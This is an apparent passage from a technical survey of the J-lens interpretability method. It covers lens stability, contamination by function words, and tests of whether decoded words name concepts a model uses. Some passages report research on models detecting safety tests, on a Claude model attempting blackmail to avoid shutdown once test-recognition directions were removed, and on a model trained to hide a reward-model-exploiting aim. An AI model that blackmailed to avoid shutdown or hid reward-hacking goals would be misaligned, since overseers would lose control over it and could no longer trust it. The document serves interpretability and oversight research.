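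Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, fitted J-lenses to Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text, using 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. For each lens, they compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between token directions at one layer matches the pattern at another. One prompt was enough to show a broad difference between early and late layers, and the layer comparisons with 100 prompts closely resembled those with 1,000.

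This result describes the overall geometry of the lens, not its word lists. CKA ignores rotation, so two lenses whose token directions differ only by a rotation would get a perfect score, although they could return completely different words for the same hidden state. CKA also covers the whole vocabulary, while a readout depends on small differences between the ten or twenty highest scores. The same limitation applies to *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a lens published on Hugging Face. The median CKA between its two halves, each fitted on 125 separate texts, was 0.997, but that doesn't measure how many of the top ten tokens changed.

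*JLD* (2026) applies a Jacobian lens to an image model and compares the subspaces, or sets of directions, that different fits select, which is closer to measuring the lens itself. Identical subspaces score 1. A lens fitted on ten images scored 0.877 against one fitted on 100, and lenses fitted on two separate halves of 50 images scored between 0.935 and 0.963 against the full fit. Because each half is part of the full set, comparing the halves with each other would be a stricter test. The paper recommends saving the image list and seed with every lens, and keeping the output target and normalization fixed when refitting.

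A common shortcut is to stop a single fit once its running average barely moves. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports final shifts of at most 1.6% for its looped model Huginn after 1,000 texts. But each new text has a smaller weight than the one before, so the shifts shrink anyway. A small shift shows that a few more texts of the same kind won't change the lens much. Comparing two separate fits tests the readout more directly.

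### Stable function words

The main problem with a stability rule is that generic tokens can be the most stable words in the list. In this invented example, two fits decode the same hidden state from a text about volcanoes:

| | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| First fit | "the", "and", "of", "a", "in", "is" | "volcano", "lava", "crater", "ash" |
| Second fit | "the", "and", "of", "a", "in", "is" | "volcano", "smoke", "island", "heat" |

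The lists share seven of 13 different words, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.54. Six of the seven shared words are function words. Among content words, the lists share only one of seven, for a similarity of 0.14. Keeping only words that appear in both lists therefore makes the contamination worse, because it raises the share of function words from 60% to 86%.

Keeping only recurring words can favor common words because the component that all hidden states share often gives them scores well above the cut-off, so small changes to the lens don't remove them. Suppose the lowest score in the top ten is 4.0 and each refit adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every score. "The" scores 6.1, more than four standard deviations above the cut-off, so it almost never drops out. "Crater" scores 4.3 and stays in the list about 73% of the time. Under a rule that requires a word to appear in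 four of five fits, "the" is practically certain to remain, while "crater" has only a 58% chance, even though it might be the more informative word.

The logit lens is an extreme example because it involves no fit, so it always returns the same list. He et al. print its top tokens on Ministral for a prompt about weekdays and another about the Eiffel Tower. At the first position of both prompts, the top token is the fragment "Krie" at nearly every layer from 8 to 25. Repeating the analysis would return "Krie" every time, though it evidently has nothing to do with weekdays or the Eiffel Tower.

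A stop list wouldn't remove "Krie" or some ordinary words that behave the same way. Huang and Wang found that "photo", "image" and a pair of asterisks tended to top the readout for almost every picture. When they subtracted the average state of a set of reference images, the share of 128 images for which the object's name reached the top ten rose from 0.8% to 69.5%. But when they read each position separately and kept every token's highest score, subtracting the average lowered the share from 6.3% to 1.6%.

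Gurnee and colleagues deleted the words that kept recurring in their template lens. This worked well, but they call it "not a principled approach".

### Combining stability with a frequency control

To avoid counting generic tokens as evidence of stability, one can compare the fits' agreement on the same prompt with their agreement on different prompts. Suppose the second fit's list for a text about music contains the same six function words and four unrelated content words. Its Jaccard similarity with the first fit's volcano list is 6/14, or 0.43. Most of the 0.54 for the two volcano lists therefore comes from words the lens returns for any text. A comparison with random tokens would not reveal this, because two random lists of ten from a vocabulary of 50,000 almost never share a word, so any real pair of lists would look stable.

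For individual words, it helps to count the fits and the prompts separately:

| | Appears for many unrelated prompts | Appears for few unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in most fits | Probably generic, like "the" | Best candidate for a signal, like "volcano" |
| Appears in few fits | Probably an oddity of one fit | Noise, or a real word near the cut-off |

The stability rule is most useful for the bottom row. A particular J-lens may add a few odd tokens to all its readouts, and a new fit could show that they come from that lens rather than the model. The top left cell still requires judgment, since the Chinese tokens that appeared when Qwen read puns and poems also recurred across many texts. Subtracting the average readout from each fit before counting would remove many generic tokens from the lists. Each fit needs its own average, computed on the same reference texts.

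No published study seems to have combined a stop list with a stability rule for lens readouts. The closest comparison comes from research on word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector learned from the words around it. In *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis*, Dritsa, Thoma and colleagues (2022) looked for words whose use changed between the 1990s and the 2010s. Different seeds produce different vectors, so they ran each method ten times and compared the most changed words for all 45 pairs of runs. They measured agreement by the top-$k$ overlap defined above, with $k$ between 10 and 1,000.

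For one method, called Compass, Dritsa and colleagues also tried removing the 200 most frequent words and every word with fewer than 200 occurrences at the same time, and the lists became more stable. The second cut removed about 95% of the vocabulary in each decade. Rare words have unreliable vectors, so removing them could easily explain the whole improvement. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the volcano example, where removing common words lowers the agreement. The experiment also can't show how function words affect stability, because Dritsa and colleagues had replaced stop words with a placeholder before they started.

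Dritsa and colleagues' results show that the most stable method isn't always the most informative. Comparing each word's nearest neighbors gave the most consistent lists, but these were mostly verbs and were hard to connect to Greek history. The original version of Compass was somewhat less stable but found words such as "haircut", which had come to mean a cut in government debt during the financial crisis. They chose Compass for the rest of their analysis.

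A similar experiment on lenses would be feasible. Fitting a J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on one Nvidia A40 graphics processor, so five English and five Chinese fits would take about 110 hours, roughly their estimate for a single fit on the standard 1,000 texts. One could then apply the stability rule with and without a stop list, on prompts with known intermediate concepts, and count how many concepts and generic tokens survive. Reporting the results separately for refits within a language and across languages would show whether the best rule for one also works for the other.

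## Testing whether a decoded word names something the model uses

A decoded word can appear after every refit, or recur as reliably as "Krie", without showing how the model reaches its answer. "Spider" is more convincing, but partly because the reader already knows which animal spins webs. *J-Space* lists three requirements for claiming to have found a concept inside a model: a way to identify and interpret it, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses the same representation in different contexts.

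### Five criteria

The first requirement is easier to test if one asks whether the word depends on the input, agrees with an independent measure, and adds anything to the visible text. Causal effect and use in more than one task bring the total to five criteria.

The table shows these tests applied to "spider", decoded from the prompt about the web-spinning animal, and to "however", decoded in an invented example. In this example, a model reads the hotel review "The room was clean, quiet and close to the beach. We won't be coming back." At the last period, "however" ranks near the top of the readout.

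| Criterion | "Spider" passes if | "However" passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the input | "Bee" replaces it when the animal makes honey | It drops when the guests can't wait to come back |
| Agrees with an independent measure | A probe fitted to other descriptions of spiders also responds | A probe fitted to sentence pairs that people labeled as contrasting also responds |
| Causal effect | Replacing it with "ant" changes the number of legs | Suppressing it changes the star rating the model predicts |
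| More than one task | The same replacement also changes answers about diet | The same suppression also changes a summary of the review |
| Beyond the visible text | The prompt never mentions a spider | It reveals a contrast that counting the review's words would miss |

"Spider" passes the third test because replacing it with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. No published study seems to have run all five tests on "however", but the tests don't depend on a word's part of speech.

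### Specificity to the input

The best test changes as little of the prompt as possible. Gurnee and colleagues wrote a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was gone. In one version the user had taken a standard dose of 1,000 mg, and in the other a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the J-lens returned "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the lower dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

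A decoded word can depend on the input and still be the wrong name for what the model represents. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, nearly all of them reached the top 25 within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. With lists of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words the model had read at any one point.

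"Whale" would pass a simple specificity test because the animal words mostly disappear as soon as the list switches to colors. But the model hadn't read about a whale, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the related words jointly represent the category. Similarly, if "however" also appears in hotel reviews that praise everything, it may belong to a group of words typical of reviews and be unrelated to the guests' decision.

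### Agreement with an independent measure

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with a natural-language autoencoder, a trained system that describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences. They used both to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a safety test without saying so. The J-lens score was the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar".

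The autoencoder method flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. The researchers compared these with 594 unflagged positions and got an AUC of 0.853. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

An AUC of 0.853 shows good agreement, but the score wouldn't reliably detect flagged positions. With that AUC, a threshold could mark 77% of the flagged positions and 23% of the others. Across all 94,000 positions, that threshold would mark about 150 flagged positions and more than 21,000 unflagged ones.

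The two methods also aren't fully independent, because both decode the same model's hidden states into language. The outside researcher who reviewed the work for Anthropic thinks both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, and treats their agreement as some support for each method.

Researchers can also check a decoded word by changing the prompts, which requires no second decoding method. Gurnee and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, and the average score fell on all 11 sets, significantly on eight. They also compared 16 sets of evaluations with ordinary Claude conversations, and ten scored higher. The other six did not, either because the model didn't recognize them as tests or because the two words didn't capture that recognition.

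An independent measure is easier to find for "however" than for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. People can label whether two sentences contrast, and a researcher can compare those labels with the word's score.

### Causal effect

To test whether decoded words affect the output, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the soccer and rugby coordinates of the hidden states at every token position, and the model answered "Rugby".

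If $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the J-lens directions for the original word and its replacement, the swap is

$$D=[d_s\;\;d_t], \qquad c=D^{+}h, \qquad h'=h+D(\tilde c-c)$$

The pseudo-inverse $D^{+}$ gives the two coordinates $c$ of the hidden state along these directions, and $\tilde c$ is the same two numbers in reverse order. For example, if the direction for "soccer" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "rugby" is (0, 1, 0), the swap changes the state (4, 0.5, 2) to (0.5, 4, 2). The third number stays the same because neither word's direction has a component there.

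Any other representation of rugby might work just as well. To find out, the researchers took the concept vectors described earlier and split each one in two. The "J-space component" is the part that a weighted sum of 16 J-lens directions can reproduce. It accounts for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder accounts for the rest. They scaled all the changes to the same size and counted how often the replacement word reached the model's top five outputs:

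| What they swapped | Replacement in top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders | 5% |

The remainder's small effect fell to zero when they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, so that effect had passed through the J-lens directions.

The equal scaling matters for interpreting the 59%. Variance grows with the square of length, so a component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length. Scaling both parts to the same size made the J-space component almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it naturally is. The experiment shows that the J-space component has much more effect per unit of length than the remainder, but not how much of the vector's natural effect comes from that component.

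Testing J-lens directions on the model's output is also somewhat circular, because the lens finds the directions that make a word more likely. Multi-step questions avoid most of this circularity, since the swapped word isn't the answer. On 50 such prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

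Swapping the concepts "spider" and "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers "8" and "6" directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the concept swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained a little of the direction for "8", and "ant" a little of "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers then repeated the multi-step test with probes fitted without the lens. On 90 prompts, swapping the probes' J-space components changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, about as often as swapping the J-lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainders worked 28% of the time, but 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates at their normal values. The remainders had a larger effect than in the first experiment, but most of it again passed through the J-space.

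In another experiment, researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. Across 100 concepts, the model named the added concept in most trials. It mentioned "lightning" when asked what it had detected, but not earlier in its answer, so the direction didn't simply make it say the word as soon as it could. This shows that adding the direction can cause the model to report the concept, but doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

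The result of a causal test also depends on the lens. On multi-step prompts, removing a J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens direction. A word can therefore fail the test because the lens supplied a poor direction for it.

Interventions are hardest to interpret when the model writes at length afterward. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. With the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" removed, it wrote this in 3% of runs and tried blackmail in 13 of 180.

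They conclude that recognizing the test had kept the model from blackmailing in some cases. The outside reviewer objects that removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words. If the model doesn't write "this is a test" in its reasoning, that omission alone could change its behavior. A researcher who suppressed "however" and then let the model write a long answer would face the same problem, but could avoid it by asking for a star rating straight away.

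### Use in more than one task

If the model uses the same decoded concept to answer different kinds of questions, replacing it should change the answer to any question that depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and each time the model's answer changed to the correct one for China.

Over a larger set with countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Success varied by category, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none for numbers. Swaps worked best for words that were strongly present before the intervention, and number words were the least present. The model may do arithmetic with small numbers elsewhere, or the single-token directions may not match its own representation of them.

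A word can also be used in one task and ignored in another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
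| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readouts for all four tasks. Over eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions like the first two almost every time and left the other two tasks largely unaffected. To continue the passage, the model needs information about which language it is writing in, but it doesn't use the "Spanish" direction for this. A researcher who had tested only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use what the word names.

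The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. In another experiment, prompts hinted at a concept such as France, and the task was either to name that concept or to name a different one. Removing the concept's direction in the earlier part of the middle layers barely affected the model's answers when it was supposed to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the direction in the later part made the model less likely to say the word in both tasks. A claim that the model uses a decoded word therefore needs to specify the task and the range of layers.

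Any claim that a model uses "however" should also specify the task. A model might use a contrast to predict the next sentence without using the "however" direction to summarize a review, or the reverse.

### Information beyond the visible text

Decoding adds little if the decoded words only repeat what the transcript shows. One way to test this is to decode a model trained to hide something. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly scored those recipes higher. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens decoded at the start of its answers, even after prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit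 lens found neither in the trained model.

"Reward" would fail the specificity test in this model because it appears whatever the prompt is about, just as "the" does in other readouts. Subtracting the model's average readout could remove it. The word becomes informative when readouts are compared between models rather than between prompts. The outside reviewer was impressed by this result but warns that such training may make a model represent its narrow topic all the time. Hidden aims that arise in other ways may be harder to find.

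That reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, because averaging over ordinary text gives only noisy directions. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and would value more data on false positives.

A commenter on the review tested a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. The commenter had labels for when the model did this and had registered the success criterion in advance. The lens-based detector scored 0.746 on new data, while a baseline that used only the words of the transcript, giving more weight to rarer ones, scored 0.690. The detector didn't beat the baseline by the margin set in advance, so the test doesn't establish that decoding adds anything to reading the transcript.

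To check for false positives, the commenter removed the hints from the same inputs but kept the labels from the hinted versions. With nothing hidden to find, a good detector should score no better than guessing. It scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance and reports that the expected false positives didn't appear. But if guessing gives 0.5, as it does for an AUC, the whole interval lies slightly above chance, and some of the 0.746 could come from features of the questions that happen to correlate with the labels.

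The result is reassuring about one detector on one model. It doesn't show how often a striking word in a single list is misleading, because a detector combines evidence from many examples, while a person may react to one word such as "fraud".

For "however" in the hotel review, the word-count baseline is harder to beat than the absence of "but" suggests, because the review contains "won't", which often signals a complaint. A fair test needs reviews that use the same words with and without the contrast.

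### Content words that fail and function words that pass

The evidence so far shows that a decoded content word doesn't necessarily name something the model uses. "Spanish" didn't affect how the model continued the passage, and "whale" appeared in the readout when the model had processed only "shark". Huang and Wang also found the content words "photo" and "image" for almost every picture.

A decoded word doesn't have to be a content word to be informative. "BUT" appeared in Claude's readouts specifically after answers it didn't prefer, and the Chinese phrases for "what does this mean" affected how Qwen handled puns.

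"Damn" is a similar case. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept reached the top five decoded tokens in nearly every trial, and "damn" did so in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model. "Damn" never appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

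"Damn" names no subject matter, and a filter for filler words might well remove it, but it distinguishes the two instructions and the two models. The researchers tentatively interpret it as a reaction to failing at the task, but point out that the instruction may have triggered it. They didn't test its causal effect, so "damn" passes the test of specificity but hasn't yet been put through the others.

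### Who did what to whom

A list of correct words can still leave out how they relate. *A Bag of Concepts?* gives the example of a readout with "model", "user" and "deceive", which doesn't show who plans to deceive whom. The paper tests whether the J-lens preserves such roles, using 2,400 sentences per model about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. Each set of sentences varies who acts on whom and which person is mentioned first, so word order alone doesn't reveal the roles.

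A linear probe tried to determine a person's role from four versions of the hidden state at the end of the sentence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| State without its J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
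| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The model clearly represents the roles, but almost none of that information is in the part of the representation that the J-lens can decode into words. The gap remained with more flexible probes. The differences between the last two rows are less informative, because the random subspace is the same for every sentence, while the J-space component uses different tokens for each one.

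The mixture of noise and grammatical terms among the top tokens doesn't fill this gap. "Passive" may correctly describe a sentence, but it doesn't tell the reader whether the doctor treated the nurse. Keeping function words in the list wouldn't help much either. "By" could also indicate a passive sentence, but an unordered list doesn't show which noun follows it.

The causal results are more mixed. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's name reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%. Its accuracy at matching people to professional cues stayed at 92%, and removing a random subspace had almost no effect specific to roles. J-lens directions can therefore matter for a task even when a probe can't read the relevant information from them. The other two models showed no damage clearly specific to roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only instruction-tuned model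 and was larger than the other Gemma, so either instruction tuning or size could explain why the two Gemmas differed.

In two of the three models, pushing hidden states along a direction fitted to the roles changed which person the model named. However, the paper's measure of whether the model had reassigned the roles changed no more than in control tests. The editing method also failed a check in which swapping "doctor" and "nurse" had to change the probability of the other word by 0.05, but changed it by at most 0.0048. The study edited one position at one layer, while Gurnee and colleagues swapped words at every position and over many layers, which may explain why their swaps worked and these didn't. The negative steering result is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than the probe results, which don't depend on any edit.

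### Tokens, groups, features and directions

A single token is the simplest unit to decode, because each token has a known direction that a researcher can measure or swap. But many concepts have no single-token name. For example, models that give each digit its own token have no token for 22, although the outside reviewer thinks they probably have a direction for it.

An interpretation based on a group of related tokens depends less on the exact word decoded. Gurnee and colleagues gave J-lens readouts to an AI agent that had to judge 18 claims about what a model was representing in six transcripts. They instructed it to look for themes rather than one exact term, and to give more credit to ideas that appeared across several layers or nearby positions. On four transcripts, it did about as well as an agent given natural-language descriptions of the hidden states.

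On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, while the natural-language method scored 10.0 and 9.9. On the first, it found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", but these words didn't show whether the model suspected a test. The comparison is biased toward the natural-language method, because that method also supplied the reference answers.

Grouping words can also hide a useful distinction. Only "BUT" was specific to Claude's violated preferences, though it generally makes sense to group "but", "although" and "despite" as contrast words.

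Features shared by several tokens divide the vocabulary more finely. He et al. split the score for "bug" into contributions from such features. On Qwen3.5-2B, insect-related features contributed more in text about insects, and software-related features more in text about programs. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the model scored "bug" 20.37 points above "insect", and the features that contributed most to this gap concerned software defects.

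To test this more widely, they used a benchmark of sentences in which an ambiguous word has a labeled sense. For each sense, they chose the eight features that best distinguished it in training sentences. They then predicted the sense in new sentences from the sum of those features' contributions:

| Used to predict the sense | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
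| Eight features, chosen with shuffled labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Whole state passed to the unembedding matrix | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |

A few features therefore recover most of the information about a word's sense, which the token's score alone doesn't show. But the test measures only whether the features distinguish the senses, not whether the model uses them to do so. The features also describe some models poorly. When He and colleagues rebuilt the unembedding matrix of Gemma-4-E2B from its features, the top token stayed the same for only 33% of hidden states.

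This method could be especially useful for function words. A high rank for "however" probably reflects word frequency if most of its score comes from a feature it shares with "the" and "of", but more likely reflects a contrast if most comes from a feature it shares with "but" and "although". Dividing the score by feature could also separate the two meanings of "well" or "like". Nobody appears to have tried this on discourse markers.

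A direction can be real even if no word names it. For example, a probe finds the roles in the doctor and nurse sentences almost perfectly, but no decoded word expresses them. Gurnee and colleagues also found that most sparse autoencoder features don't align with a small set of J-lens words. Excluding features that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% did. Many of the others track syntax or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

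Some unnamed directions can be named later. Gurnee and colleagues used their template lens, which builds directions for whole words, to decode "photosynthesis" where the J-lens gave only "phot". They also replaced the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven while the model answered a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the directions for the names' first fragments, "tch" and "beeth", couldn't produce this change.

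To support a causal claim, it seems best to start from the direction and treat the word as its label. In the hotel example, a researcher could fit one direction to labeled contrasts and take another from the J-lens for "however". If suppressing the fitted direction changes the predicted star rating and suppressing the J-lens direction doesn't, the model probably uses the contrast, and "however" is only an approximate name for it.
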